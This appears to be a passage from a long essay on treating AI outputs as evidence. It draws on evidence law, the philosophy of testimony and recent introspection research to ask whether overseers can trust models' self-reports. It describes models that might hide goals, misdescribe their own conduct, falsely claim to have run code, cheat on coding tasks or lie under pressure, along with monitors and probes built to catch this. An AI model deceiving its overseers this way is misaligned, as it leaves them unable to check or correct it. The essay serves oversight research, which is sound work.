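Roth rejects the argument, made by some defence lawyers, that machine output is the programmer's hearsay and that the programmer should therefore have to testify. In a case about a gas chromatograph, which measures substances in blood, a federal appeals court observed that the technicians could not independently have confirmed or denied that the blood contained drugs, and could only refer to the machine's data. Roth compares the programmer to an expert witness's PhD adviser, who influenced the expert's opinion but didn't form it. The comparison suits language models well, since their developers often can't predict their answers.

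Roth also sees no need to decide whether machines think, and argues that courts should test a machine's credibility if doing so helps juries decide accurately.

### Three black box dangers

The drafters' notes to the hearsay rules, in *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013), list perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in evaluating a witness. Lawyers usually add sincerity. Roth has a matching list of three "black box dangers" for machines.

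Falsehood by design covers machines that people build to mislead, such as the Volkswagen diesels whose software reported misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. It also covers machines that learn to mislead because doing so helps them reach a goal. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to it.

Inarticulateness means that a machine works correctly but its output leads people to the wrong conclusion. Roth imagines an eyewitness who says they are "damn sure" about a suspect and means about 80 per cent sure, while the jury takes it to mean 99. A diagnostic program that reports a "most likely" cause of death creates the same problem. So does an accurate thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct, if a party presents its reading as the temperature of the room.

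Analytical error means that the machine gets the answer wrong, perhaps because of a coding mistake or a bad input. If an officer runs a breath test too soon after a suspect has vomited, for example, the machine may measure alcohol left in the mouth instead of alcohol from the lungs. Machine learning adds further causes. Roth describes a hypothetical crime-detection system that learns from 300 street encounters and concludes that anyone who shakes hands three times in a row is probably dealing drugs.

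### Self-reports, chains of thought and internal readings

Roth wrote before modern chatbots existed, but her framework applies easily to them. It classifies evidence by what a party wants to prove with it, so a transcript's value as evidence may depend on the model's credibility for one purpose but not for another.

A self-report that a developer offers as true is exposed to all three dangers. Training may have favoured reassuring answers, which would be falsehood by design. A model that reports it was not "aware" of being in a test may be using the word differently from the auditor, which is inarticulateness. The model may also make an analytical error if it has no usable access to the state in question and gives the explanation a person would give instead.

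If a model's chain of thought includes a plan to delete a log file and the model then deletes it, an overseer can treat the plan as part of what the model did. But if a developer offers a chain of thought to show why the model behaved well, its value as evidence depends on its credibility. Omissions then matter as much as false statements, because an account that leaves out the decisive step will mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

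Activations are more like the knife. The developer has to show that this model computed these numbers on this input, but the numbers are not claims. A reviewer can't see deception by looking at thousands of numbers, so researchers have to interpret them, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The probe's result is a claim, and it can be wrong in the same way as the rule about handshakes. A probe trained on examples of simple lies may be detecting something else those examples have in common.

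| Evidence | What the developer wants to prove | Depends on credibility? | Danger to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a refusal | The model refuses such requests | No | None of the three; check that the prompts are realistic |
| "I have no hidden goals" | The model has none | Yes | Falsehood by design |
| Written plan, followed by the act | The model wrote the plan before acting | No | None of the three; check that the log is complete |
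| Written reasons for an answer | Those reasons produced the answer | Yes | Inarticulateness, through omission |
| Stored activations | The model computed these numbers | No | None of the three; check authenticity |
| A probe's score | The model treated a statement as false | Yes | Analytical error |

### When two machines disagree

In 2011 somebody strangled a twelve-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, a former college soccer coach who had dated the boy's mother. None of the samples from the scene matched his DNA, but analysts couldn't tell whether he had contributed to a mixture found under one of the boy's fingernails. In 2014 the creator of a program called TrueAllele analysed the data and reported "no statistical support for a match". A year later a new district attorney had the same data run through a rival program, STRmix, which calculated that Hillary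 was 300,000 times more likely than a random person to be a contributor.

Courts in many places had accepted both programs as reliable. As Roth explains, tests on samples with known contributors can show how often a program wrongly includes an innocent person. They are much less help with a figure like 300,000, because there is no true value to compare it with. The figure expresses uncertainty and depends on assumptions that nobody can fully verify. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state laboratory had not done its own required validation studies. Hillary was acquitted in September 2016.

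A human analyst would have had to explain the disagreement under cross-examination. Roth proposes several substitutes for cross-examination when the evidence comes from a machine. The first apply before anyone uses the machine on a case. California, for instance, requires whoever gives a breath test to watch the suspect for fifteen minutes beforehand. Independent experts can also inspect the software. One expert who reviewed a breath-testing machine used in New Jersey documented 19,500 errors in its code and thought nine of them could affect the reading.

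Before trial, the opponent would get access to the machine and could run it with different inputs and assumptions, much as a lawyer asks an expert hypothetical questions. The proponent might also have to disclose the machine's earlier outputs. Roth gives the example of a party who photographs an accident from several angles and brings only the best picture to court. A developer who presents only one of fifty transcripts is doing much the same.

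At trial, the opponent could attack the machine's credibility with evidence of its inconsistent results or its makers' bias. The judge could warn jurors about particular weaknesses, or the law could require corroboration from a second machine. Under that rule, prosecutors would have had to drop the Hillary case before trial.

Roth also considers the constitutional right of criminal defendants to confront "the witnesses against" them. Its framers had in mind an English practice in which justices of the peace took sworn statements in private, and the Crown then used the documents at trial in place of the witnesses. Roth sees a similar danger in secret software built for prosecutors, who can also try one program after another until they get the result they want. Lower courts have routinely rejected the argument that the right covers machine output.

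In 2017, Roth suggested that if a machine can answer questions, a court might let lawyers question it before the jury or depose it outside court. That suggestion now looks less remote than it did then. Roth expected an oath and a face-to-face meeting to add nothing, unless the machine was a robot programmed to show physical signs such as sweating.

### Should hearsay cover AI?

Roth opposes a general rule that would exclude risky machine evidence in the way the hearsay rule excludes people's statements. Such a rule would be hard to draft and might exclude useful evidence such as Google Earth's, and the hearsay rule itself has many critics. By contrast, Jeffrey Bellin, the Vanderbilt professor who worries about police officers quoting ChatGPT, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to the abstract that Solum reproduces. Witnesses would then generally be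 unable to repeat a chatbot's output to the jury, just as they generally can't repeat another person's words. Some AI statements would still be admissible, and Bellin considers the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to sorting them.

The federal rules committee had already considered whether the hearsay rule could serve this purpose. In its May 2025 report to the judiciary's standing committee, Furman wrote that the rule was "likely to be inapplicable" because cross-examination is the solution to hearsay and "a machine cannot be cross-examined".

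This is an odd argument for leaving AI statements outside the hearsay rule, since courts exclude hearsay precisely because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. The rule applies even if the speaker has died, and the statement stays out unless it fits an exception. The committee's argument makes more sense as a point about remedies. A party with a hearsay problem can often solve it by calling the speaker to testify, but no one can call a breath-testing machine. If the hearsay rule covered AI statements, all AI evidence would have to come in through exceptions, and a writer on Pace University's law blog argued in 2025 that most of those assume a human speaker. The exception for excited utterances, for instance, assumes that a person in shock has no time to make something up.

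Other hearsay exceptions fit better. Roth notes that in 1993 a federal appeals court treated a machine's measurements of glasses found at a robbery as hearsay, but admitted them under the residual exception, which covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. Under the business records exception, courts trust records that a company makes to run its business more than those it makes for a lawsuit. In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to admit a train driver's accident report as a business record because it was mainly useful to the railway in litigation. An overseer could similarly distinguish a status message that a model produces on every job from an answer it gives to a safety auditor.

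English criminal law has a narrower rule. According to Roth, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering the output must prove that the information was accurate. This rule would cover a mistyped coordinate, but not a false statement that a model learned to make in training.

### Cross-examining a model

The committee's premise is plainly true of a thermometer, but not so clearly true of a language model. Unlike a lawyer questioning a human witness, an auditor can ask a model the same question in a thousand separate conversations, and the model can't keep its answers consistent by remembering what it said in the others.

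Repeating a question is a good way to expose inconsistent answers, but consistent answers prove much less. A thousand answers from the same weights are not equivalent to the accounts of a thousand independent witnesses. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose also that every model without a hidden goal would deny having one every time it was asked, and that 95 per cent of models with one would do the same. After a thousand denials, the overseer should put the chance that the model has no hidden goal at about 51 per cent, and another thousand denials would not change that estimate.

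The wording of a question can also change the answer. A model may deny editing any files outside its folder, then apologise for doing so when the auditor asks which files it edited. Human witnesses are suggestible too, which is why a lawyer usually can't put leading questions to a friendly witness. Cross-examiners can, because a hostile witness has reasons to resist. A model may go along with the suggestion, in which case its confession is no more informative than its denial. The auditor can test for this by asking the same leading questions about files the model certainly never touched. If it confesses to those too, its other confessions are weak evidence.

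Memory is another difficulty. A human witness can remember things that were never written down. If an auditor opens a new conversation and asks a model about a job it did last month, the model usually has only the logs or notes somebody gives it. Like the auditor, it then has to rely on a record of what happened.

Prosecutors also cannot charge a model with perjury. A developer can retrain it after catching a false answer, but this is an unreliable deterrent because training that penalises only detected false answers may produce a model whose false answers are harder to detect.

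So lawyers could question a model at length, but they would learn most by treating the questioning as an experiment, with neutral wording, control questions and facts they can check independently. This resembles Roth's proposal to let opponents run a machine with different inputs. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth argues that courts rely too much on cross-examination even for witnesses who can appear in person, such as eyewitnesses identifying a suspect. An honest eyewitness who picked the wrong man may stay confident even under long questioning.

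### Taking a speaker's word

Philosophers disagree about when one person may believe something just because another person said it. Reductionists hold that trust in testimony needs support from other evidence. David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), arguing that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, an overseer needs evidence that a model's self-reports have been accurate before relying on them, and accuracy on other subjects is not enough. A model may have been right about thousands of historical dates without giving anyone a reason to believe its account of its own goals.

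Some reductionists would trust a speaker without a full track record. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, argued in 1994 that hearers should monitor a speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. This is sensible with people, who may hesitate or contradict themselves, but it works poorly on a speaker trained to sound credible. If human raters preferred confident, detailed answers during training and couldn't check whether they were true, the model would learn to give such answers whether or not they were true. The usual signs of a good witness would then be weak evidence that the model's reports were true.

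Anti-reductionists make trust the default. Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Without the tendency to believe, children could hardly learn anything. In a modern version of this view, Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that a hearer may accept an intelligible message presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. He argued this partly on the grounds that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source tends to present truths.

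It is doubtful how far Reid's case for trusting testimony by default applies to a language model. He pairs a tendency to tell the truth with a tendency to believe what others say, and a model trained for approval may have only part of the first, inherited from the human writing it learned from. Even if the default does apply, hearers have to give it up when they have good reason for doubt, such as knowing that the speaker's training rewarded credible answers on a subject nobody could check. The two theories may still differ on whether to trust a model's answer to an everyday question about history, but under either one, an overseer asking about hidden goals needs independent evidence.

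The assurance view starts from what speakers do when they tell somebody something. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that they take responsibility for the truth of what they say, and so give the hearer someone to hold to account as well as evidence to interpret, whereas a footprint provides only evidence. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had made a similar point a century earlier, in a line that Roth quotes: "to assert a proposition is to make oneself responsible for its truth".

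A model can write "I take full responsibility", but nobody can sue it or send it to prison, and it's far from clear that blame means anything to it. Shilun Zhou, a doctoral student in law, similarly uses a theory of judicial virtue to argue that a chatbot is incapable of moral motivation, so a judge can't justifiably believe its statements as testimony (abstract in HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted*, 2026).

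On the assurance view, a self-report is probably not testimony, though it could still be useful evidence, as a footprint is. A developer could adopt the model's statement and take responsibility for it, but the assurance would then be the developer's. Critics of the assurance view have long objected that accepting responsibility for a claim doesn't make it true. This is a serious weakness for an overseer, who needs to know whether the model is safe before an accident happens, not just whom to blame afterward.

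### An instrument or an informant?

If a model can't give its word, perhaps people rely on it as they rely on a thermometer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whom Roth cites, considers knowledge from instruments closely related to knowledge from testimony. In both cases, a person accepts a claim because its source is reliable in the circumstances. A thermometer, for example, has to work and be in the right place. This approach lets an overseer set aside whether the model is honest and ask whether it is well calibrated.

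People trust a thermometer partly because they know what moves it. Heat expands the liquid, whatever temperature the owner would like. A chatbot is more like a thermometer whose maker kept adjusting it to give readings that pleased customers. It might still be accurate on days when customers could check the temperature for themselves. An overseer who treats a self-report as an instrument reading has to show that the answer depends on the model's internal state, and not just on the question or the training.

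Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, objects that people don't treat AI systems as instruments. Following the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, Petruzella distinguishes an informant, whose claims people challenge and hold to standards, from a source such as a thermometer. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive. Yet if a chatbot reports that it finds a problem interesting, the same people dismiss the report without considering it. Petruzella argues that this dismissal has the structure of prejudice, because the listener discounts the claim based on the kind of speaker who made it and not on any fault in the claim.

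Petruzella claims only that people should evaluate AI systems' reports by the procedures they apply to other testimony, not that the systems have feelings or that their reports deserve much confidence. Petruzella also accepts that training casts doubt on anything a model says about its inner life. If developers train a model to deny being conscious, its denials are suspect, and so are any claims of consciousness or expressions of uncertainty it was trained to make.

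The obvious reply is that a model's statements about history come from historians' work, while its statements about itself draw on descriptions of human experience, which can't show what is happening inside a neural network. Petruzella answers that people trust a model on history mainly because they can check it, and that humans also report their own feelings without outside proof. The first answer concedes a good deal, because it makes trust depend on a record of successful checks, as Hume did, and models do not yet have such a record for reports about their feelings.

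Discounting a whole category of claims isn't always prejudice. If a manufacturer recalls a batch of thermometers because of a production fault, the owner of one has good reason to distrust it before looking at any readings. Facts about how developers train models can justify doubt in the same way, but they can't justify doubting only the unwelcome answers. Petruzella's complaint has force here, because people tend to accept a model's denial that it has feelings and explain away a claim that it does, although training shapes both. A developer would make the same mistake if its safety case quoted a model's statement that it has no hidden goals, while its welfare assessment dismissed the model's report of distress as an artefact of training.

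Petruzella also asks sceptics to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. One possible answer is an experiment in which researchers change a state inside the model, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the model's report matches the new state.

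## Do models' reports about themselves track what happens inside them?

Several research groups have run versions of that experiment. A report is state-dependent if it changes to match the altered state. A report can be correct without being state-dependent. For example, a chatbot that describes itself as a neural network is right, but it learned to write that in training and would write it whatever its activations were.

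Overseers may want reports on at least four subjects:

| Subject of the report | Example | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A momentary internal state | "Something just made me think of bread" | A concept that researchers planted |
| The reasons for an answer | "I chose this washing machine because it is quiet" | The model's choices when the noise levels change |
| Past conduct | "I ran the code before I answered" | The logs |
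| A disposition | "I would refuse to help hide a safety fault" | The model's behaviour in many such situations |

A model might report accurately on one of these and badly on the rest, just as a person can know they have a headache and be wrong about what caused it. Most experiments test reports of momentary states, because researchers can plant a state in the model and check the report against it. Safety cases depend more on reports about reasons, past conduct and dispositions.

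### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the best-known version at Anthropic. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The resulting list roughly represents bread. If researchers add a large enough multiple of it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, the model starts talking about bread.

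In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, then asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the bread pattern, starting just before the question and continuing from there. On others, Lindsey added nothing. The prompt was the same in both cases, so a model that relied on the prompt alone could only guess whether a pattern had been added.

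A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before writing the word itself. Without that last requirement, a model might pass by writing "bread" for no apparent reason, reading it back, and inferring that somebody had interfered, which anyone reading the transcript could also do.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the patterns were injected at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no. The model didn't answer yes more often, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain its successes.

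In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed. That setup is closer to the situation of an auditor who doesn't already know what to ask about. The successful replies also included vivid descriptions of what the injection felt like, which Lindsey could not verify and suspected the model had made up.

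Given these figures, a yes is much more informative than a no. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the real false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent, so a yes is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio. A developer who quotes a self-report in a safety case will usually be quoting a no. If the model answers no on the other 80 per cent of injection trials, the likelihood ratio of a no is about 0.8, because the model also answers no on almost every untouched trial. An overseer who had put the chance of an injection at 50 per cent would then lower it only to about 44 per cent.

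Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover any current frontier model. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models tested and did best, which suggests newer models may do better. Among the other models, though, capability didn't predict success very well.

### Eight models that noticed nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight smaller models, of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. Ferrara zeroed, scaled, replaced or added noise to some of a model's activations, rather than planting a concept, while the model worked on ordinary benchmark questions. Ferrara then asked the model whether its computation had changed.

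Ferrara scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Over more than 11,000 pairs of runs, the models scored 0.5007.

The activations nevertheless contained information about the changes in the two models where Ferrara trained probes on them. The probes distinguished altered runs from untouched ones with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. After Ferrara fine-tuned one of the models to report such changes, it classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched runs correctly, so the test wasn't too hard for a model of this size. Without such training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but stated less confidence in it on altered runs. This suggests that an untrained model can come close to reporting a change.

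Lindsey's models may have done better because they were probably much larger and because they were tested with planted concepts rather than scrambled activations. But other experiments on open models show that the same model can pass or fail depending on how researchers set up the test.

Prompt wording can greatly affect whether a model reports a change in its internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during one exchange, removed it, and asked in the next whether the model had detected it. The probability of a yes was 0.3 per cent, against 0.2 per cent with no injection. Adding a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states raised the probability to 39.9 per cent with an injection, but only to 0.8 per cent without. With or without the document, the signal of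 the injection was strong in the later-middle layers and faded in the last two or three. Overseers can't simply adopt the document, because it cut a Llama model's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent.

Accuracy also depends on which layer researchers alter. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7 per cent when they made it six layers later. A failure at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

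In the same study, a probe could identify the altered sentence 37 per cent of the time before the model had any training, against 11 per cent by chance. Alterations leave traces that are easy to read even when the weights are random, so a model could succeed by learning to report those traces, without any general ability to examine its own computation.

### The default answer is no

Post-training, the training that follows the text-prediction stage, turns a model into an assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Developers may then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

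A team from Anthropic's fellows programme, MIT and elsewhere studied the effect of these stages in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B published snapshots from each stage, so the team could see when that model's answers became informative. Supervised fine-tuning didn't help, but after DPO the false alarms almost disappeared while some correct detections remained.

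Inside Gemma, the team found components that push the model towards answering no by default. An injection activates other components that suppress these, which allows the model to answer yes. The default is strong. When the team removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while the false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Fine-tuning models on answers that affirmed having thoughts also raised detection substantially.

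Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar arrangement in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They altered one of ten positions in a prompt, or none, and asked the model which. Some attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) influenced whether the model reported any change, and others helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group, the model tended to answer "none" even though the second group was still supplying the location.

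A developer who trains a model to deny having inner states may be suppressing reports that an overseer would want. A denial could mean that nothing happened inside the model or that the relevant information never reached its answer, and an overseer can't tell which from the transcript.

### What a model notices

A model that correctly reports an injection may be unable to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported up to 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time. "Apple" made up three-quarters of its wrong guesses and was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess.

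The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete, pleasant words with little connection to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the content, they should sometimes have guessed something related, such as "cake" when the concept was bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this with an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people confidently give wrong explanations of their own behaviour.

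Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but the researchers ran only 30 such trials on one and 50 on the other, so they could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few per cent. Their other controls are less reassuring. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of injected trials, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen answered yes more often to the real question than to either of these, so the effect was real, but part of the raw detection rate may have come from agreeing with whatever the prompt suggested.

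In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the models were detecting injections specifically or just anything odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, but its activations were left alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both appeared to pass Lindsey's test, but they often labelled these trials as injections. When given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose no interference, even though the instruction to be obsessed was in the prompt.

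Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection than state dependence. They want evidence that the model represents facts about its own states and doesn't merely react to them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold could be very accurate without representing any such facts. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on the change in the right way.

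Overseers can leave much of that dispute to philosophers, because a warning can be useful even if its source doesn't understand it, as with a smoke alarm. The confusion between prompts and injections matters more in practice. If a report of interference could mean either that somebody tampered with the activations or that a user typed something strange, an overseer has to investigate before concluding anything.

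### Reasons, dispositions and past conduct

A model's correct report about its reasons can be misleading, because the model may have worked out the answer without consulting its internal states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned, such as by saying that the capital of France is Rome. From a few examples, the models learned to predict how strongly each of the conflicting beliefs registered in their activations. They may have done this without any insight into why they answered as they did, just by learning which names tend to produce which result. Singh and colleagues later trained a simple classifier on only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and it did as well as the models or better. On one measure in Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57 per cent of the time and the model 48 per cent.

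To rule out such shortcuts, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters with randomly generated preferences, which nobody could guess. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and hardly at all about its price. The model saw pairs of products and the correct choices, but never a description of the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight a character gave to each feature.

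Early in training, the model's choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights its choices implied. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences. Because both versions chose well, an overseer could not have used their performance to decide which one's account to believe. In two smaller Qwen models, the stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the models' own choices.

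The researchers then compared the insides of 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. In the more accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. An overseer could in principle check for this overlap without reading the report. However, the check has worked only for simple preferences of invented characters, and a model that had learned to conceal a preference might behave differently.

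Lindsey tested a model's reports about its past conduct by putting an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asking whether the model had meant to say it. The model replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial, but injected the bread pattern into the activations from before the word appeared, and this time the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer depended on its earlier internal state, as state dependence requires, but was still false, because Lindsey had put the word there. An overseer who wants to know what a model did should therefore look at the logs first.

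### Training a model to answer questions about itself

Ordinary training rewards models for true statements about the world much more than for true statements about themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tried to correct this in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The lab gave the model Qwen3.6-27B an extra role, the observer, alongside the user and assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and answers questions about it in the third person. Because the observer is a separate role, the lab could reward it for accuracy alone, without also requiring helpfulness or politeness.

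The training questions all had answers that the researchers could check. For some questions, the observer saw a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. The researchers sampled five replies and had another model write the question and the correct answer from them. For other questions, they told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the reply without seeing the instruction. A later stage asked how an edit to a prompt would change the assistant's behaviour, and the researchers determined the answer by making the edit and sampling new replies. Further training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

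They then tested the observer on kinds of misconduct that were not in its training. These included changing a moral judgement to please the user, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and claiming to have run code that never ran. In one transcript, the assistant made a false claim about running code and repeated it when the user asked. The observer identified the claim as false.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
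|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, with the assistant answering about itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to describe activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is the main evidence that the observer has inside information. If it had only learned general facts about how Qwen behaves, larger models should have been able to learn them from the same examples. The researchers attribute the result to the observer sharing the assistant's weights and activations, which gives it access to whatever the assistant computed while writing a reply, whereas an outside model gets only the text.

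That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison may exaggerate the advantage. Both outside models scored well below the monitor that only read the transcript and had no special training. They may have been poor monitors to begin with, or the training may have made them worse. Either would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to inside information.

As a side effect, the training raised the score from 0.776 to 0.892 when the researchers put the questions directly to the assistant. They aren't sure why. The ability may have spread from one role to the other, or the assistant's behaviour may have become easier to judge.

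An AUROC of 0.907 means that the observer gives a bad transcript a higher score than a good one about nine times in ten. The share of its accusations that are correct may differ, because it also depends on how common misconduct is. The coding test had only 40 cases, and the researchers studied a single model with its written reasoning switched off. They did not test models with deliberately implanted hidden goals. Hidden goals are a hard case for this method because every training answer comes from behaviour that somebody can sample, so a goal that never appears in the samples is never the answer to a training question.

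Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a narrower approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). They had a model follow its answer with a separate confession of any instructions it had broken. They rewarded the confession only for its honesty, so admitting a violation did not lower the score for the answer. When the model lied or cut corners in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training modestly improved the confessions' honesty. The Transluce researchers point out that such methods are limited because a model can sincerely misdescribe what it did. Rewarding honesty does not by itself improve the model's knowledge of its own conduct.

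### Where a denial comes from

Developers also train models on questions about themselves whose answers nobody can check. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the origin of one familiar answer, the denial of consciousness. Šekrst used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers had published both the training texts and snapshots of the models at many stages. Šekrst gave the models the same forty items, collected about 90,000 continuations, and counted the relevant phrases in the training texts.

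The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) that Pythia learned from. In a newer collection of mostly web text, close to the one used for OLMo 2, it occurs about once in every four billion tokens. It occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in the example dialogues for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, and 4,907 times per billion in the preference data.

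The probability that OLMo 2 would follow "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings" stayed close to zero through four trillion tokens of training, although Šekrst had expected the model to learn this denial from the many chatbot transcripts on the web. Supervised fine-tuning then raised the probability from 0.1 to 25 per cent. Preference training halved the rate at which the model claimed inner states when asked directly.

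The finished model's answers depended heavily on how Šekrst asked:

| Prompt | Denied | Asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| The same, in one word and without hedging | 15 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| The same, ignoring your guidelines | 6 of 25 | 19 of 25 |

When Šekrst asked for a diary entry "as yourself", the model almost always described a human's day, with walks by the river and jogs through the park. Without the invisible formatting markers that signal the assistant's turn, the share of replies in which the model described itself as an AI fell from 34 to 5 per cent.

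Šekrst sets two conditions for treating a self-report as evidence of what it reports. The reference condition requires the "I" in the report to refer to the system producing it. A base model, which has had no post-training, fails this condition because it writes "I" for whatever character the text calls for. The causation condition requires the reported state to help produce the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is no evidence of today's weather, even if the speaker was honest and correct at the time.

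Šekrst derives a three-part test of admissibility from these conditions, and a report has to pass every part. One part, frame invariance, requires the answer to stay the same when the question is reframed without changing its content, even if the prompt presupposes the opposite. Another, self-specificity, requires "I" to refer to the system under all those framings.

A self-report can satisfy the remaining clause, on provenance, in two ways. It passes if no stage of training selected texts that made its wording the model's default answer. Every deployed assistant has been through post-training, so Šekrst thinks none of their reports can pass this way. The other way is state dependence, which requires researchers to identify an internal state by something other than the reports it is supposed to explain, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed and show that the report changes.

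A study that Šekrst discusses shows why the state must be identified independently of the model's reports. Researchers built a "consciousness" pattern by subtracting a model's activations for denials of consciousness from those for affirmations. Adding the pattern made the model claim consciousness, but the pattern might simply be a tendency to write such claims. Lindsey's bread pattern meets this requirement because it came from a prompt about bread, not from reports of thinking about bread.

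Like Petruzella, Šekrst concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. Šekrst would exclude both rather than give them a little weight, because readers mistake them for first-person accounts.

### How far the argument reaches

Šekrst's models have between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than any leading assistant. The phrase counts don't depend on model size, and Šekrst cites a survey of 115 models from more than 25 providers that found trained denial to be widespread. It is less clear that large models' reports don't depend on their internal states. Šekrst ran no injection experiments and claims only that nobody has shown such dependence for these reports, adding that a negative result from such a small model would be hard to interpret.

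Preference training can make a model's reports depend to some extent on its internal states, even when the training data rewards only better text. In OLMo 3.1 32B, reports of injections began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one after this kind of training. Šekrst argues correctly that preference training can't by itself establish a link between reports and states, because the people or programs choosing between answers see only text. But some link can still arise as a by-product, so a developer has to test whether it has.

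Requiring frame invariance seems too strict. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, adding one document raised the probability of detection from almost nothing to 40 per cent, so the reports plainly fail the requirement. Yet with that document in place, the model was about fifty times as likely to say yes after an injection as without one. If researchers have measured a report's error rates under one fixed wording, an overseer can learn something from the report under that wording. Failing frame invariance is a better reason for doubt when nobody has measured the error rates, as with reports of consciousness.

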